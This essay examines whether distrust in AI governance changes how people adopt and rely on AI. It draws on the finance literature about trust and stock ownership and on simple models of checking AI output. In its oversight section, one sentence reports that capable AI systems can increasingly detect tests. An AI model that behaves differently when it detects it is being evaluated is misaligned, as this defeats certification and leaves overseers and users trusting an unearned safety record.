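# Does public distrust in AI governance change how people adopt and depend on AI?

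## What it means to distrust AI governance, and to depend on AI

AI governance is the set of laws, regulators, company rules and outside checks meant to keep artificial intelligence safe and fair. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey of US adults, 49% used AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, while 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. The two groups must overlap by at least 16% of adults, which is about a third of chatbot users. In finance, distrustful people are less likely to own shares. Distrust of AI's overseers may likewise keep some people away from AI, in which case even more people would use chatbots if they had faith in the rules. Or distrust may leave the number of users unchanged but make them more careful. Telling these possibilities apart requires precise definitions, because "trust" and "use" each cover several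 things that can change independently.

### Four kinds of trust

Economists and pollsters usually define trust as the belief that a person or institution will behave as well as one expects. Algan's *Trust and social capital* defends this definition for use in official statistics. Kinds of trust differ in whom or what the belief is about.

Generalized trust is the belief that most people can be trusted. Researchers mostly measure it with one survey question asking whether people hold that belief. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Trust in One Another* reports that 46% of American adults did in 1972 and 34% did in 2023–24. But in a 25-country survey, also from Pew, 55% of Americans did. The 21-point gap between these last two figures is a good reason to compare only people who answered the same survey, and not to rely on the percentage from any one survey.

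Institutional trust is general confidence in bodies such as government, parliament and the courts. It is loosely associated with generalized trust. In the OECD's *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (2026), a study of mostly wealthy countries, 54% of people who trusted others also trusted their national government, compared with 14% of people who did not trust others. Nearly half of those who trusted others therefore lacked trust in their government. Many people trust their neighbours but not the state. In a 2025 survey by Pew Research Center, 44% of US adults trusted all or most people in their neighbourhood, while the Washington Examiner's *Public trust in the government at one of its lowest points* (2026) put trust in the federal government that year at 17%. Even if all of that 17% also trusted their neighbours, about a quarter of adults would trust their neighbours but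 not the federal government.

Confidence in AI governance is the narrower belief that AI is adequately regulated and responsibly developed, and distrust in AI governance is the absence of that belief. A person can think well of the courts and the tax office and still conclude that lawmakers are years behind on AI. The belief concerns both the government that writes the rules and the companies that build the systems, and people do not always judge them alike. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a 2023 survey, representative of the US population, that asked separately about trust in government, AI companies and AI systems. People with more trust in government were more likely to favour regulating AI, while people with more trust in the companies or the systems were less likely to. Trust in government and trust in AI companies or systems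 are therefore not a single attitude.

Trust in AI is a willingness to be vulnerable to what an AI system says or does. It depends partly on how able the system seems, which people can judge from their own experience without any view on regulators. Someone who has used a chatbot for a year to fill in tax forms and has never caught a mistake may trust its tax answers completely, yet assume that its maker would sell their conversations to any buyer.

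Countries with very different levels of trust in institutions can also have similar levels of trust in AI. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026) compares Denmark and Romania. In spring 2026, 67% of Danes and 25% of Romanians tended to trust their parliament, but Romanians scored 4.1 on a seven-point scale of trust in AI and Danes 3.8. Romanians also rated the safeguards around AI as more adequate, 4.2 against 3.7. In this pair, the country with more confidence in AI governance also had more trust in AI, despite its lower trust in parliament. Two countries are weak evidence, and the AI scores come from online panels in which 56% of the Romanians held a degree. Still, the comparison makes it risky to use trust in parliament as a proxy for trust in AI.

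### Using AI and depending on it

Adoption is whether a person or firm uses AI at all. Intensity of use is how often they use it and how important the tasks are. Reliance is acting on an AI output in a particular case.

Suppose an office worker asks a chatbot to tidy twenty emails a day and rereads each one before sending it. Her colleague uses the same chatbot once a year, to ask whether two medicines are safe together, and takes them because of its answer. A survey of adoption would count both people as users, and a survey of frequency would rank her far above him. Neither would show that only he relied on an unchecked answer for something serious.

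Adoption itself is hard to measure. Lucau and colleagues found three figures for Romania: 17.8%, 62% and 83%. The lowest, from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, counts people who had used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) in the previous three months. The middle one, from the same online panel with a high share of graduates, counts people who used any kind of AI at least every few months. The highest, from a commercial survey, counts people who used AI in at least one context, however rarely. Romania ranks last in the EU on the Eurostat figure but ahead of Denmark on the panel figure.

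People's own reports of how much they rely on AI are only a rough guide to their behaviour. In an experiment, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' ratings of their own reliance on an AI system with how often they followed its recommendations. The correlation was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. People who reported relying on the system more did tend to follow it more often, but their ratings were not enough to predict what any one person would do.

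Part of the reason is that trust is an attitude and reliance is an act. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) give the example of a bank client, who may distrust an adviser but still decide that taking the advice is the best option, or trust the adviser in general but reject a particular tip. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out that people also follow AI for reasons unrelated to trust, such as saving time or effort. They distinguish overreliance, a single lapse such as accepting a wrong answer, from overdependence, a long-run pattern of substituting the system for one's own judgement and learning. Overdependence can develop even if the system never gives a wrong answer. Most experiments in this field measure overreliance over an hour or less, so they provide little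 evidence about overdependence.

### Appropriate reliance, in two ratios

Whether more reliance on AI is better or worse depends on whether the system is right. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Overreliance is following it when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right.

To measure this, researchers need to know what the person would have decided alone. If a doctor and an AI system both diagnose pneumonia, nobody can tell from the outcome whether the doctor relied on the system or merely agreed with it. So in the standard experiment, participants give an answer, see the AI's advice, and then give a final answer. Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases where the first answer matches the advice and compute two ratios from the rest.

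Relative AI reliance measures how often people accept a correction they need. It is the share of cases where the person ends up right, among those where the person started out wrong and the AI was right.

Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which a person's final answer is right, out of all cases in which their initial answer was right and the AI's was wrong.

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla each make the same 20 yes-or-no decisions with advice from an AI. Before seeing the advice, they all give the same answers, 12 of them right. The AI is right on 14. Anna weighs the advice each time, Ben always takes it, and Carla never does.

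| First answer | AI advice | Decisions | Anna ends right | Ben ends right | Carla ends right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Wrong | Right | 6 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 4 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 20 | 14 | 14 | 12 |

Anna's relative AI reliance is 3 out of 6, or 50%, and her relative self-reliance is 3 out of 4, or 75%. Ben scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and Carla scores the reverse. Someone who always told good advice from bad would score 100% on both and get 18 right.

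Anna and Ben both get 14 answers right, so accuracy alone would not separate a person who thinks from a person who clicks "accept". Simple agreement doesn't measure reliance well either, because Carla's final answers match the AI's in 10 of 20 cases though she ignored it throughout. An older measure, used in 10 of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), counts any final answer that matches wrong advice as overreliance. By that measure, Carla overrelied in 2 of the 6 cases where the AI was wrong.

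Both ratios matter because a change that raises one can lower the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared different styles of AI explanation. Participants who saw explanations with examples accepted needed corrections more often than those who saw which features had driven the AI's answer. But they were less likely than participants who saw no explanation to keep their own correct answer when the AI was wrong. The examples seem to have made the advice more persuasive, whether or not it was right.

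Actual scores are far below 100%. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to sort hotel reviews into genuine and fake. Without explanations, participants accepted the AI's corrections of their mistakes 30% of the time and resisted wrong advice 72% of the time, so underreliance was the bigger problem. But the researchers had picked the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them, and seeing that many errors may well make people warier than they would be with a good system. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), which used a different task and measure, participants overrode wrong advice only about 40% of the time. No natural level of reliance exists to compare other results with, so the useful comparison is between groups within one experiment.

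A low relative self-reliance is not always a mistake, either. Schemmer and colleagues note that if the AI's errors follow no pattern a person could spot, the best policy is to follow the more accurate party every time. Ben's habit would be right for someone who couldn't tell the four bad tips from the six good ones, since it yields 14 right answers and Carla's yields 12. So if an audit makes a system more accurate, people who follow the system more readily afterwards may be acting sensibly.

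The ratios work better for yes-or-no questions than for conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that a chatbot's answer may be partly right, that users refine it over many exchanges, and that advice about a career or a marriage can't be checked against a correct answer. For such uses they suggest tracking other behavior, such as whether people check sources or notice errors that the experimenters have planted.

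### Three answers to test

Visible oversight is regulation, auditing or certification that users know about, whether or not it affects the system. If a government introduces a safety certificate for AI advisers and distrust falls, what happens to the way people depend on AI?

One possibility is that reliance improves. People who had been rejecting good AI advice out of general suspicion begin to accept it, while still catching the errors they caught before. Relative AI reliance then rises, and relative self-reliance holds steady or also rises.

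Another possibility is that the certificate breeds overtrust, meaning more trust in a system than its reliability warrants. People take the seal as a sign that somebody else has done the checking, and they become less vigilant about looking for errors themselves. Relative AI reliance also rises in this case, but relative self-reliance falls. If Anna came to accept five of the six good corrections and to resist only one of the four bad ones, she would still finish with 14 right answers, and a study that measured only her accuracy would find no effect. This possibility is worth taking seriously because, according to *Earned, Not Manufactured* (Gulati, 2026), trust in chatbots often comes from human-like cues and cognitive biases, whether or not the system meets any standard.

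The remaining answer is a selection effect, in which average behaviour changes because different people use AI, even though no individual behaves differently. Suppose 50 people use an AI adviser and resist wrong advice 75% of the time. The certificate then draws in 50 newcomers who resist it 25% of the time and would have done so without the certificate. The average drops from 75% to 50%, which looks like overtrust, although no one has become less careful. If the newcomers had instead been unusually cautious people whom distrust had kept away, the average would have risen and looked like an improvement.

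More than one of these could be true, for different people or tasks, and they call for different remedies. Overtrust would be a reason to change what a certificate says. If the problem is many careless new users, that would be a reason to teach them to check AI output.

Some kinds of evidence separate the three better than others. Theorists can work out what sensible people would do under given assumptions, but not whether anyone does it. Surveys cover whole populations, but a link between distrust and low use could mean that distrust reduces use, that low use leads to distrust, or that education or income affects both. Country averages are worse still, because they can miss patterns among individuals. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) found that individuals who trusted their government were more optimistic about its use of AI, but high-trust countries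 were not reliably more optimistic than low-trust ones.

Experiments identify causes through random assignment. In a survey experiment, researchers show randomly chosen people a description of an AI product with or without regulation, so a difference in their answers must come from the description. These answers are still only statements about what people would do. Experiments with certificates also record whether participants act on the advice, so researchers can compute both ratios. But most such studies give the advice to everyone who signed up, so they cannot show a selection effect. Their participants are also seldom the people who would make the decision in real life. Raees and Papangelis counted lay people or crowd workers in 20 of their 22 studies. In laboratory markets, participants decide with real money whether to buy at all, and the experimenter can observe both who enters and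 how they behave afterward, but the product is very simplified. Scandals, bans and new laws involve real users and real stakes, but other things change in the same weeks, so researchers need a comparison group that the event did not affect. The records they work from also usually count use, not whether anyone checked the answer.

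## The finding in finance: distrustful people stay out of the stock market

Shares have earned far more than government bonds over the long run, yet many people who could afford them own none. In 2003, 66% of households of over-50s in Sweden held shares directly or through funds, compared with 8% in Italy. Economists call this the limited participation puzzle. They usually explain it by the fees investors must pay and the time it takes to learn how to invest. These could easily put off someone with €2,000 to invest, but they don't explain well why rich people stay out. Among the wealthiest 5% of the over-50s households, only 25% in Spain and 34% in Austria held any shares.

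Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2008) proposed in *Trusting the Stock Market* that many people stay out of the market because they fear being cheated. The paper compares the stock market to a three-card game on the street. A passer-by can watch enough rounds to work out the odds and still refuse to play because she doesn't trust the dealer.

### The threshold

Their model has one investor and two assets. The safe asset turns each euro into S euros after a year. Shares turn it into R euros on average if everyone is honest. But the investor thinks there is a probability p that her shares will be worth nothing because the company is a scam, its manager steals the money or her broker runs off with it. Guiso and colleagues define trust as 1 − p. This is the investor's own belief, which may be far from the real rate of fraud.

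Suppose all her money is in the safe asset and she considers moving one euro into shares. With probability 1 − p she gains R − S on average, and with probability p she loses S. A risk-averse person normally gives a loss more weight than an equal gain, because a euro matters more to her when she is poorer. But an investor with no shares is equally rich whatever the stock market does, so for the very first euro the gain and the loss carry the same weight. She buys if

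(1 − p)(R − S) > pS, which simplifies to (1 − p)R > S.

She therefore stays out whenever p exceeds (R − S)/R. With gross returns of 1.10 on shares and 1.04 on the safe asset, the threshold is 0.06/1.10, or about 5.5%. She buys some shares at p = 5%, when she expects a return of 0.95 × 1.10 = 1.045 from them, but none at p = 6%, when she expects 1.034. Guiso and colleagues used average American returns since the Second World War, 1.12 and 1.05, which give a threshold of 6.25%.

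Whether she should buy any shares doesn't depend on her wealth or her risk aversion. Risk aversion affects only how many she buys. A more risk-averse investor who puts p at 2% should own a few shares, while a less risk-averse one who puts it at 7% should own none. Spreading an investor's money over twenty companies doesn't help if she thinks they are all equally likely to cheat, because she still expects to lose the same fraction of it.

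The 5.5% threshold is high because p applies every year. Someone who believed in a 5.5% chance each year would expect a 67% chance of losing their whole stake at least once in 20 years, which is much worse than the record of American shares. Guiso and colleagues reply that distrustful people don't trust the record, that few statistics exist on brokers who run off with clients' money, and that by one estimate more than half of corporate fraud goes undetected. Smaller frauds are more common, but people would have to think them more likely before staying out. If cheats took half of the investor's holding, the threshold would double to 10.9%. So when entry is free, only people with a very pessimistic view of the market should stay away.

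### What a fixed cost adds

Owning shares usually has a fixed cost. Suppose it is €100 a year in fees and time. An investor with €10,000 and complete trust puts half of it into shares. If shares return 1.10 and the safe asset returns 1.04, she expects to earn €300 more than the safe asset would pay, which covers the cost. If she then comes to believe that p is 2%, the expected return on shares falls to 1.078, and the expected gain from each euro falls from 6 cents to 3.8. She also wants fewer shares, because they are now riskier as well as less rewarding. If she would now buy only €2,500 worth, she expects to gain €95, which doesn't cover the cost. She stays out, although 2% is well below the threshold of 5.5%.

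Guiso and colleagues calculated how much wealth a moderately risk-averse investor needs before paying a fixed cost makes sense, assuming returns of 1.12 and 1.05.

| Perceived chance of cheating | Wealth needed, relative to an investor with full trust | Share of wealth put into shares on entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 52% |
| 0.5% | 1.5 | 36% |
| 1% | 2.0 | 29% |
| 2% | 4.9 | 15% |
| 3% | No entry | 0% |

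In this calculation the fixed cost lowers the level of distrust that rules out shares from 6.25% to 3%.

The model can explain why some rich people own no shares. A fixed cost of €100 is trivial to a millionaire, and ordinary risk aversion should only make her buy fewer shares. But if she puts p above the threshold, she will buy none, however wealthy she is. Distrust is common enough among the rich for this to matter. In the Dutch survey that Guiso and colleagues used, only 40% of people in the richest quarter by financial wealth trusted others, compared with 34% in the poorest quarter. Trust is not the whole explanation, though, because share ownership rises much more steeply with wealth than trust does. Among older Dutch households, 2% of the poorest quarter and 53% of the richest held shares directly or through funds. Costs seem to keep most of the poor out of the market, while distrust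 seems to be what keeps some of the rich out.

### The Dutch, Italian and international data

In the autumn of 2003, Guiso and colleagues added questions to a household survey sponsored by the Dutch central bank. They reached 1,990 people in 1,444 households and asked the standard question about generalized trust. About 38% said most people can be trusted, and the rest said one has to be very careful or said they didn't know. The survey also recorded what each household owned.

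Trusting households were 6.5 percentage points more likely to own shares directly than distrustful households of similar wealth, income, age, education and risk aversion. This is a large difference, because only 13.5% of all households owned shares directly. The gap was 8.5 points for risky assets in general, which include funds and corporate bonds and which 42% of households owned. Trusting people also held 3.4 points more of their financial wealth in shares, a difference that Guiso and colleagues put at 15.5% of the sample average. The gap in direct ownership was no smaller among richer households, at 7.2 points for those with above-median wealth.

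Generalized trust is only a stand-in for p, since a person may trust strangers but not bankers. Nobody asked the Dutch households how likely they thought fraud was. The Italian data come closer to measuring p, because a large bank asked 1,834 of its customers in 2003 how much they trusted their bank official or broker as a financial adviser. Customers with the most trust were 16 percentage points more likely to hold risky assets than those with the least, on a base of 64%. But among customers who already held such assets, trust made no clear difference to how much they held.

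Owning stocks corresponds to adopting AI, and the fraction of wealth invested in them corresponds to how heavily people use it. Neither measures whether trusting investors check what they buy, or whether their trust serves them well. An anecdote from Guiso and colleagues suggests it may not. Before the public knew that the carmaker Fiat was in trouble, a bank strongly advised one of the three economists to buy Fiat's bonds, saying it was the largest and most solid company in Italy.

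In a comparison of 24 countries, those where the share of trusting people was 10 percentage points higher had 2.7 points more direct shareholders. The difference grew to 3.9 points when Guiso and colleagues held constant the quality of legal enforcement and whether the country had a common-law system, so low-trust countries had fewer shareholders even when their courts were equally good. In the 12 countries with data on the richest 5%, trust also accounted for half of the variation in that group's share ownership.

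If p is a prior belief, good information should weaken its influence. Guiso and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first compared countries, reasoning that wartime occupation breaks a country's record of share returns and leaves investors with less information. Among countries occupied in the Second World War, 19% of people in high-trust countries and 9% in low-trust countries owned shares. Among countries that escaped occupation, the figure was 19% in both groups. This pattern fits the prediction, but each group contains only six or seven countries, which differ in many other ways. The second test used Dutch data, in which trust raised direct share ownership by about 6 percentage points among people without a high-school education and by 1.4 points among people with one. But the second estimate has a standard error of 4.6 points, so the true effect among educated people could be just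 as large.

### Trust, or a different trait?

People who say that most others can be trusted may simply be more willing to take risks, or more optimistic. To measure risk aversion, Guiso and colleagues asked what people would pay for a ticket with a 50% chance of winning €5,000. To measure ambiguity aversion, the dislike of unclear odds, they offered a ticket with the same overall chance, but people had to work it out from two possible urns of coloured balls. To measure optimism, they asked how strongly people agreed that they expected more good things than bad to happen to them. The estimate of 6.5 points already accounts for risk aversion, and also controlling for ambiguity aversion and optimism lowered it only slightly, to 5.7.

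This offers only weak reassurance, because people offered €112 for the first ticket, which was worth €2,500 on average. Such low bids suggest that the question measured risk aversion badly, and controlling for a bad measure can't remove the influence of the real trait. Guiso and colleagues also controlled for whether people expected the stock market to rise. The estimate hardly changed, but only 255 households had answered, too few to distinguish it from zero.

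A better test uses the number of companies in which people hold shares. If buying into each additional company costs something, risk-tolerant people should hold shares in fewer companies, because they have less reason to pay to spread their risk. The model predicts that in most cases trusting people will hold shares in more companies, because they expect to keep the benefits of diversification. Trusting people did hold shares in about 0.6 more companies, when the typical shareholder had three, which is hard to explain if trust is just a taste for risk. They were also 5 percentage points more likely to buy private health insurance, whereas risk-tolerant people should be less likely to buy it, but that difference could be due to chance.

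The Italian survey measured attitudes to risk more crudely but more successfully, by asking customers whether they saw risk as a chance to profit or as something to guard against. Those who wanted protection owned fewer risky assets, and trust in the banker still mattered after Guiso and colleagues controlled for this.

### Which way the cause runs

None of these studies assigned trust at random, and controls only account for differences that were measured. Parents who own shares may teach their children both to invest and to trust strangers. Customers may trust a banker because their investments did well. Guiso and colleagues' best evidence against such explanations is Osili and Paulson's study of immigrants to the United States. The immigrants all faced the same stock market, but those from countries with better institutions were more likely to invest in it. This suggests that people bring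 their expectations of cheating with them, but they also bring their schooling and saving habits, which could explain the difference too.

Experimental evidence suggests that part of the link between trust and stock ownership comes from ownership increasing trust. Jha, Shayo and Weiss (2025), in *Financial market exposure increases generalized trust*, randomly assigned 1,036 of 1,345 Israelis to receive shares worth about $50 or $100, and the other 309 to receive none. The recipients held or traded the shares for up to seven weeks. Afterwards, 24% of the control group said that most people can be trusted, and the figure was about 6 points higher among those assigned to receive shares. The standard error was 2.8 points, so the true effect may be much smaller or larger. Trust rose even among people whose shares had lost value, which the researchers had not expected.

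An effect as large as the Israeli one would explain about half of the Dutch result. Far fewer Dutch households own shares than trust others, so a 6.5-point gap in ownership implies that owners are roughly 12 points more likely than non-owners to be trusting, and the Israeli effect is about half that size. The comparison is rough, since holding gifted shares for a few weeks is different from investing one's own savings for years, but it is a good reason to treat 6.5 points as an upper estimate of trust's effect on ownership. Frauds such as Bernard Madoff's, which damaged some investors' trust more than others', offer a cleaner test of that effect than surveys do.

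Another way to reduce the problem is to measure the trust of a person's neighbours. Georgarakos and Pasini (2009), in *Trust, Sociability and Stock Market Participation*, matched about 15,000 households of over-50s in ten European countries with the percentage of trusting adults in their region. One household's purchase of shares can hardly change a regional average. They also compared regions within the same country, which removed the influence of national laws and markets. Where the percentage of trusting people was 15 points higher, the percentage of direct shareholders was 2.1 points higher. About 13% of households in the sample owned shares. The result held when they controlled for regional economic growth and willingness to take financial risks. Regions still differ in schools, courts and history, any of which could affect both trust and investing. The published version, Georgarakos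 and Pasini (2011), used differences in the history of political institutions to test whether trust was a cause. Share ownership today cannot have changed past institutions, but those institutions may have shaped local banks as well as local trust, in which case the test would not isolate the effect of trust.

### Where trust matters most

The effect behind the 2.1-point average varied widely between countries. In Austria, Italy and Spain, where trust was low and only about 5% of households owned shares directly, ownership was 5.1 points higher where regional trust was 15 points higher. For households there with above-median wealth, the effect was 7.3 points, nearly enough to double their ownership rate of about 8%. In Sweden, Denmark and Switzerland, where both trust and share ownership were high, regional trust made no detectable difference at any level of wealth.

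Georgarakos and Pasini's version of the model helps to explain the divide by wealth. Poorer households in low-participation countries face a cost that a little more trust can't offset, or may not know that shares exist, while richer households are close enough to investing that a little more trust can lead them to do it. In the Nordic countries and Switzerland, most people may already trust enough to invest. The effect of trust in one population is therefore a poor guide to its effect in another. Regional trust had no apparent effect in France, Germany, Belgium or the Netherlands either, although Guiso and colleagues had found a large gap in share ownership between trusting and distrustful Dutch households. A person's own trust may matter even where their neighbours' doesn't, or some of the Dutch gap may exist because owning shares makes people more trusting.

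Georgarakos and Pasini also looked at trust in financial institutions' advice. In a separate European survey, 58% of respondents said they usually trusted such advice. This trust affected stock ownership about as much as generalized trust did, although the two were only weakly correlated across regions. Differences in how hard people found it to change banks did not explain the effect of trust in advice.

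### Knowledge, and other reasons for staying out

Ignorance about investing does not seem to fully explain why distrustful people stay out of the stock market, so teaching them about shares may not be enough to get them to invest. Balloch, Nicolae and Philip (2014), in *Stock market literacy, trust and participation*, used an American survey panel to score people's knowledge of investing and their trust in the stock market, stockbrokers and investment advisers. The two scores had a correlation of only 0.19, so many knowledgeable people were distrustful. Each score predicted share ownership when the other was held constant. A one standard deviation increase in knowledge went with a difference of about 11% in the probability of owning shares, and the same increase in trust went with a difference of about 17%.

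Georgarakos and Pasini also found that sociable households, those that took part in clubs, courses or voluntary work, were more likely to own shares. In the American data, this link disappeared once Balloch and colleagues controlled for knowledge, so clubs may matter because members learn about investing there. Trust still predicted share ownership after the same control, which makes that link harder to explain as a lack of information.

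Balloch and colleagues warn that their results show associations, not causal effects. People reported their shareholdings between late 2008 and early 2011 but answered the trust questions in the summer of 2011, so good or bad experiences with shares could have shaped their answers. The sample was also unusual, since 70% owned shares or share funds outside their retirement accounts.

German savers describe the obstacle differently. For *Rethinking the Stock Market Participation Puzzle*, Duraj, Grunow and colleagues (2024) held 90-minute interviews with 16 people who owned no shares and 9 investors, most of whom had started recently. The interviewers opened with a general question about money and did not suggest reasons for avoiding shares. The non-investors talked mainly about how much they would have to learn to tell good companies from bad, and how closely they would then have to watch them.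 One said that "you must be on your toes if you have stocks". In a follow-up survey of 7,780 Germans, at least 70% of non-investors and half of investors believed that shares or funds need attention at least once a week. Someone who buys and holds a fund that tracks the whole market does not need to check it that often.

The German survey challenges the model of Guiso and colleagues, in which distrustful people stay out because they expect less from shares. Non-investors expected shares to beat safe assets by 3.25 percentage points a year, and recent investors expected 3.27. If the two groups expect the same return, differences in p probably don't explain why only one group invests. The survey question may have missed some distrust, since people can believe that the market will rise and still fear that their own broker will cheat them. But the answers fit better with the other half of the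 model, the fixed cost, which these savers greatly overestimate.

Trust still mattered in the interviews, because it let some people invest without doing all the work themselves. Many of the recent investors also believed that shares need constant attention, but they entered the market with help from a relative, friend or adviser they trusted. One of them, Adam, leaves his investments to an asset manager because he has neither the time nor the expertise to manage them himself. Many of the others distrusted banks and professional advisers, whom they suspected of charging high fees, being incompetent or having conflicts of interest.

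## What theory predicts for AI use and for visible oversight

The investment model carries over to AI with a few changes. The version here is an adaptation, because Guiso and colleagues wrote only about shares. Suppose that using an AI system for a task costs k in time and fees. A good result is worth b to the user, a bad one costs her L, and she believes that the chance of a bad one is p. She uses the system if

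(1 − p)b − pL > k, which simplifies to p < (b − k)/(b + L).

The threshold for buying shares is a special case in which k is zero, b is the extra return on shares, and L is what the safe asset would have paid.

Suppose b is 10 and k is 1. If the loss from a bad result is 10, as with a dull wedding speech that she has to rewrite, the threshold is 9/20, or 45%. If the loss is 1,000, as it might be with a wrong dose of medicine, the threshold is 9/1,010, or 0.9%. Someone who puts the chance of failure at 5% will use AI for the speech but not for the dose, and doubling her estimate to 10% changes neither decision. It does change her decision when the loss is 100, because the threshold is then 8.2%. So distrust should stop few people from trying AI but many from using it for anything serious. Investing in shares resembles the serious tasks, since the investor in the earlier example risked 1.04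 to gain 0.06.

### How AI differs from shares

Trying AI is cheap and often free, so the fixed costs that make distrust matter more for investors have little effect here. Removing the trial cost entirely would raise the two thresholds above only from 45% to 50% and from 0.9% to 1.0%.

Users also get some feedback. In the 2005 working paper version of their study, Guiso and colleagues argued that wrong beliefs about fraud can last, because people need a long time to learn how common a rare event is, and those who stay out of the market gather little information. Someone who suspects that a chatbot gets one answer in ten wrong can test it with 20 questions whose answers she already knows. If she is right, she has an 88% chance of seeing at least one mistake. But if the system fails once in 1,000 tasks, the chance is 2%, and she can't learn from correct answers, however many she gets, whether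 the company sells her conversations. Confidence in AI governance should therefore matter most for failures that are rare or that users can't see.

A cheated investor loses her own money, but the user of an AI system may pass the loss on to someone else. For example, a consultant who sends out a report with a wrong figure may leave the client to pay for the mistake. If she would bear only 5% of a loss of 1,000, her threshold rises from 0.9% to 15%. She would then use a system that she thinks fails 10% of the time, so her distrust would not protect the client.

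Many people also don't choose for themselves whether to use AI. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) observe in *Delegation and Verification under AI* that employers increasingly expect their staff to use it. A worker who has to use AI can't act on her distrust by avoiding it, but she can check the results more carefully. A small investor can't check in the same way, because she can't audit a company in a few minutes.

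### Checking instead of staying out

Suppose that checking a result costs c and always reveals a bad one, which the user then throws away. Checking saves her pL on average, so she checks when pL > c. If she always checks, she gains (1 − p)b − k − c on average. If looking up the dose costs 2, she will use the system and check it as long as p is below 70%, up from a threshold of 0.9% without checking. If the check costs 20, more than the answer is worth, the threshold goes back to 0.9%.

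Distrust should therefore stop people from using AI only where the stakes are high and checking is expensive, as with advice on how to run a lawsuit. Elsewhere it should lead them to check what the AI produces. *The Checking Problem* (2026) similarly argues that in regulated firms, the cost of checking may limit AI use more than the number of errors does. A tool that copies figures out of documents can pay for itself even if staff review every output, but a tool that makes judgements can't if reviewing a judgement takes nearly as long as making it.

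Visible oversight lowers p, the failure rate users perceive, but may not lower the true rate by as much. Take L = 100 and c = 5, so that a user checks if she thinks the system fails more than 5% of the time. She believes, correctly, that it fails 10% of the time, so she checks every result at a cost of 5. Then the government introduces audits, and she lowers her estimate to 3%. She now expects unchecked errors to cost her only 3 per task, so she stops checking. If the true failure rate has fallen to 2%, her expected cost drops from 5 to 2. If it has fallen only to 8%, her expected cost rises to 8, and the audits have left her worse off even though they improved the system.

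Perceived risk could well fall further than true risk. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) argue for independent certification in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, but note that existing tests mostly measure how a model performs before release rather than what happens once people use it. The most capable systems can also increasingly detect tests. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) contend in *Don't Trust the Process* that even cryptographic and statistical methods of verifying developers' claims have loopholes that dishonest developers can exploit. These are reasons to expect a gap between perceived and true risk, but neither group measured its size.

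Oversight could instead lower the cost of checking. If auditors made developers supply sources that users can trace, c might fall from 5 to 2. A user who estimated the failure rate at 3% would then keep checking, so her cost would be 2 however often the system failed. That equals the best result above, and it doesn't depend on the audits being as good as she thinks.

In practice, a worker can check more or less thoroughly. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which each extra minute is less likely than the last to turn up an error. A worker should stop when another minute of checking would save less than a minute later. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and an error that slips through takes up 600 minutes later. A worker with accurate beliefs stops when the chance that an error remains has fallen to 0.85%.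 If the system's error rate improves from 10% to 2%, she cuts her checking from about 12 minutes to about 4, and just as many errors slip through as before. Fewer would slip through only if the system became good enough to leave unchecked.

If the error rate is 10% and she believes it is 1%, she finishes each task about 12 minutes sooner, but she misses errors she would otherwise have caught, for a net loss of about 34 minutes. If she instead overestimates the error rate by the same factor of ten, she loses only about 7 minutes. If Lijo's assumptions are roughly right, a certificate that makes people too trusting does more damage than one that leaves them too suspicious.

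Lijo tested the model on an AI reviewer that checked briefs containing nine figures each. When Lijo told the reviewer that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. It also tended to check everything or nothing, as in the simpler model. But the reviewer's instructions included the costs, which people have to guess, so the result is weak evidence of how people would behave.

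Users with accurate beliefs may still check too little when other people bear part of the cost of errors. Suppose a bad result costs 100 in total, of which the user bears 40, and checking still costs 5. Oversight cuts the failure rate from 15% to 10%, and she knows both figures. Before oversight, unchecked errors would have cost her 6 per task on average, so she checked, and the total cost was the 5 she spent. With oversight, they cost her only 4, so she stops checking. Other people now lose 6 per task on average, and the total cost doubles from 5 to 10, although the system is better and nobody has misjudged it.

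In Huang and colleagues' model of this conflict, employees can do a task by hand, use AI without checking the result, or use AI and check it. Because the employer loses more from an error than the employee does, employees who are bad at checking may rationally produce worse work with AI than without it. A better system can add to the problem because more of them stop working by hand. Overestimating the AI has the same effect, while underestimating it leads more people to do the work themselves.

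To illustrate how real data would fit the model, Huang and colleagues took one clinician from a chest X-ray dataset. Working alone, the clinician got 17 of 38 cases completely right. The AI got 14, and the clinician using the AI got 15 in about a third less time. A difference of two cases could easily be chance, but the model would produce this pattern if the clinician valued the saved time more than the lost accuracy.

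### Risk compensation

Since the 1970s, economists have debated a similar problem with cars, called risk compensation, in which people respond to a safety measure by taking more risks. Peltzman's *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) concluded that drivers had responded to car safety rules by driving less carefully. Later studies found a smaller response. Crandall and Graham's *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (1984) found that drivers did take somewhat more risks, but that the safety devices saved many more lives than were lost this way. Garbacz's *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no compensation.

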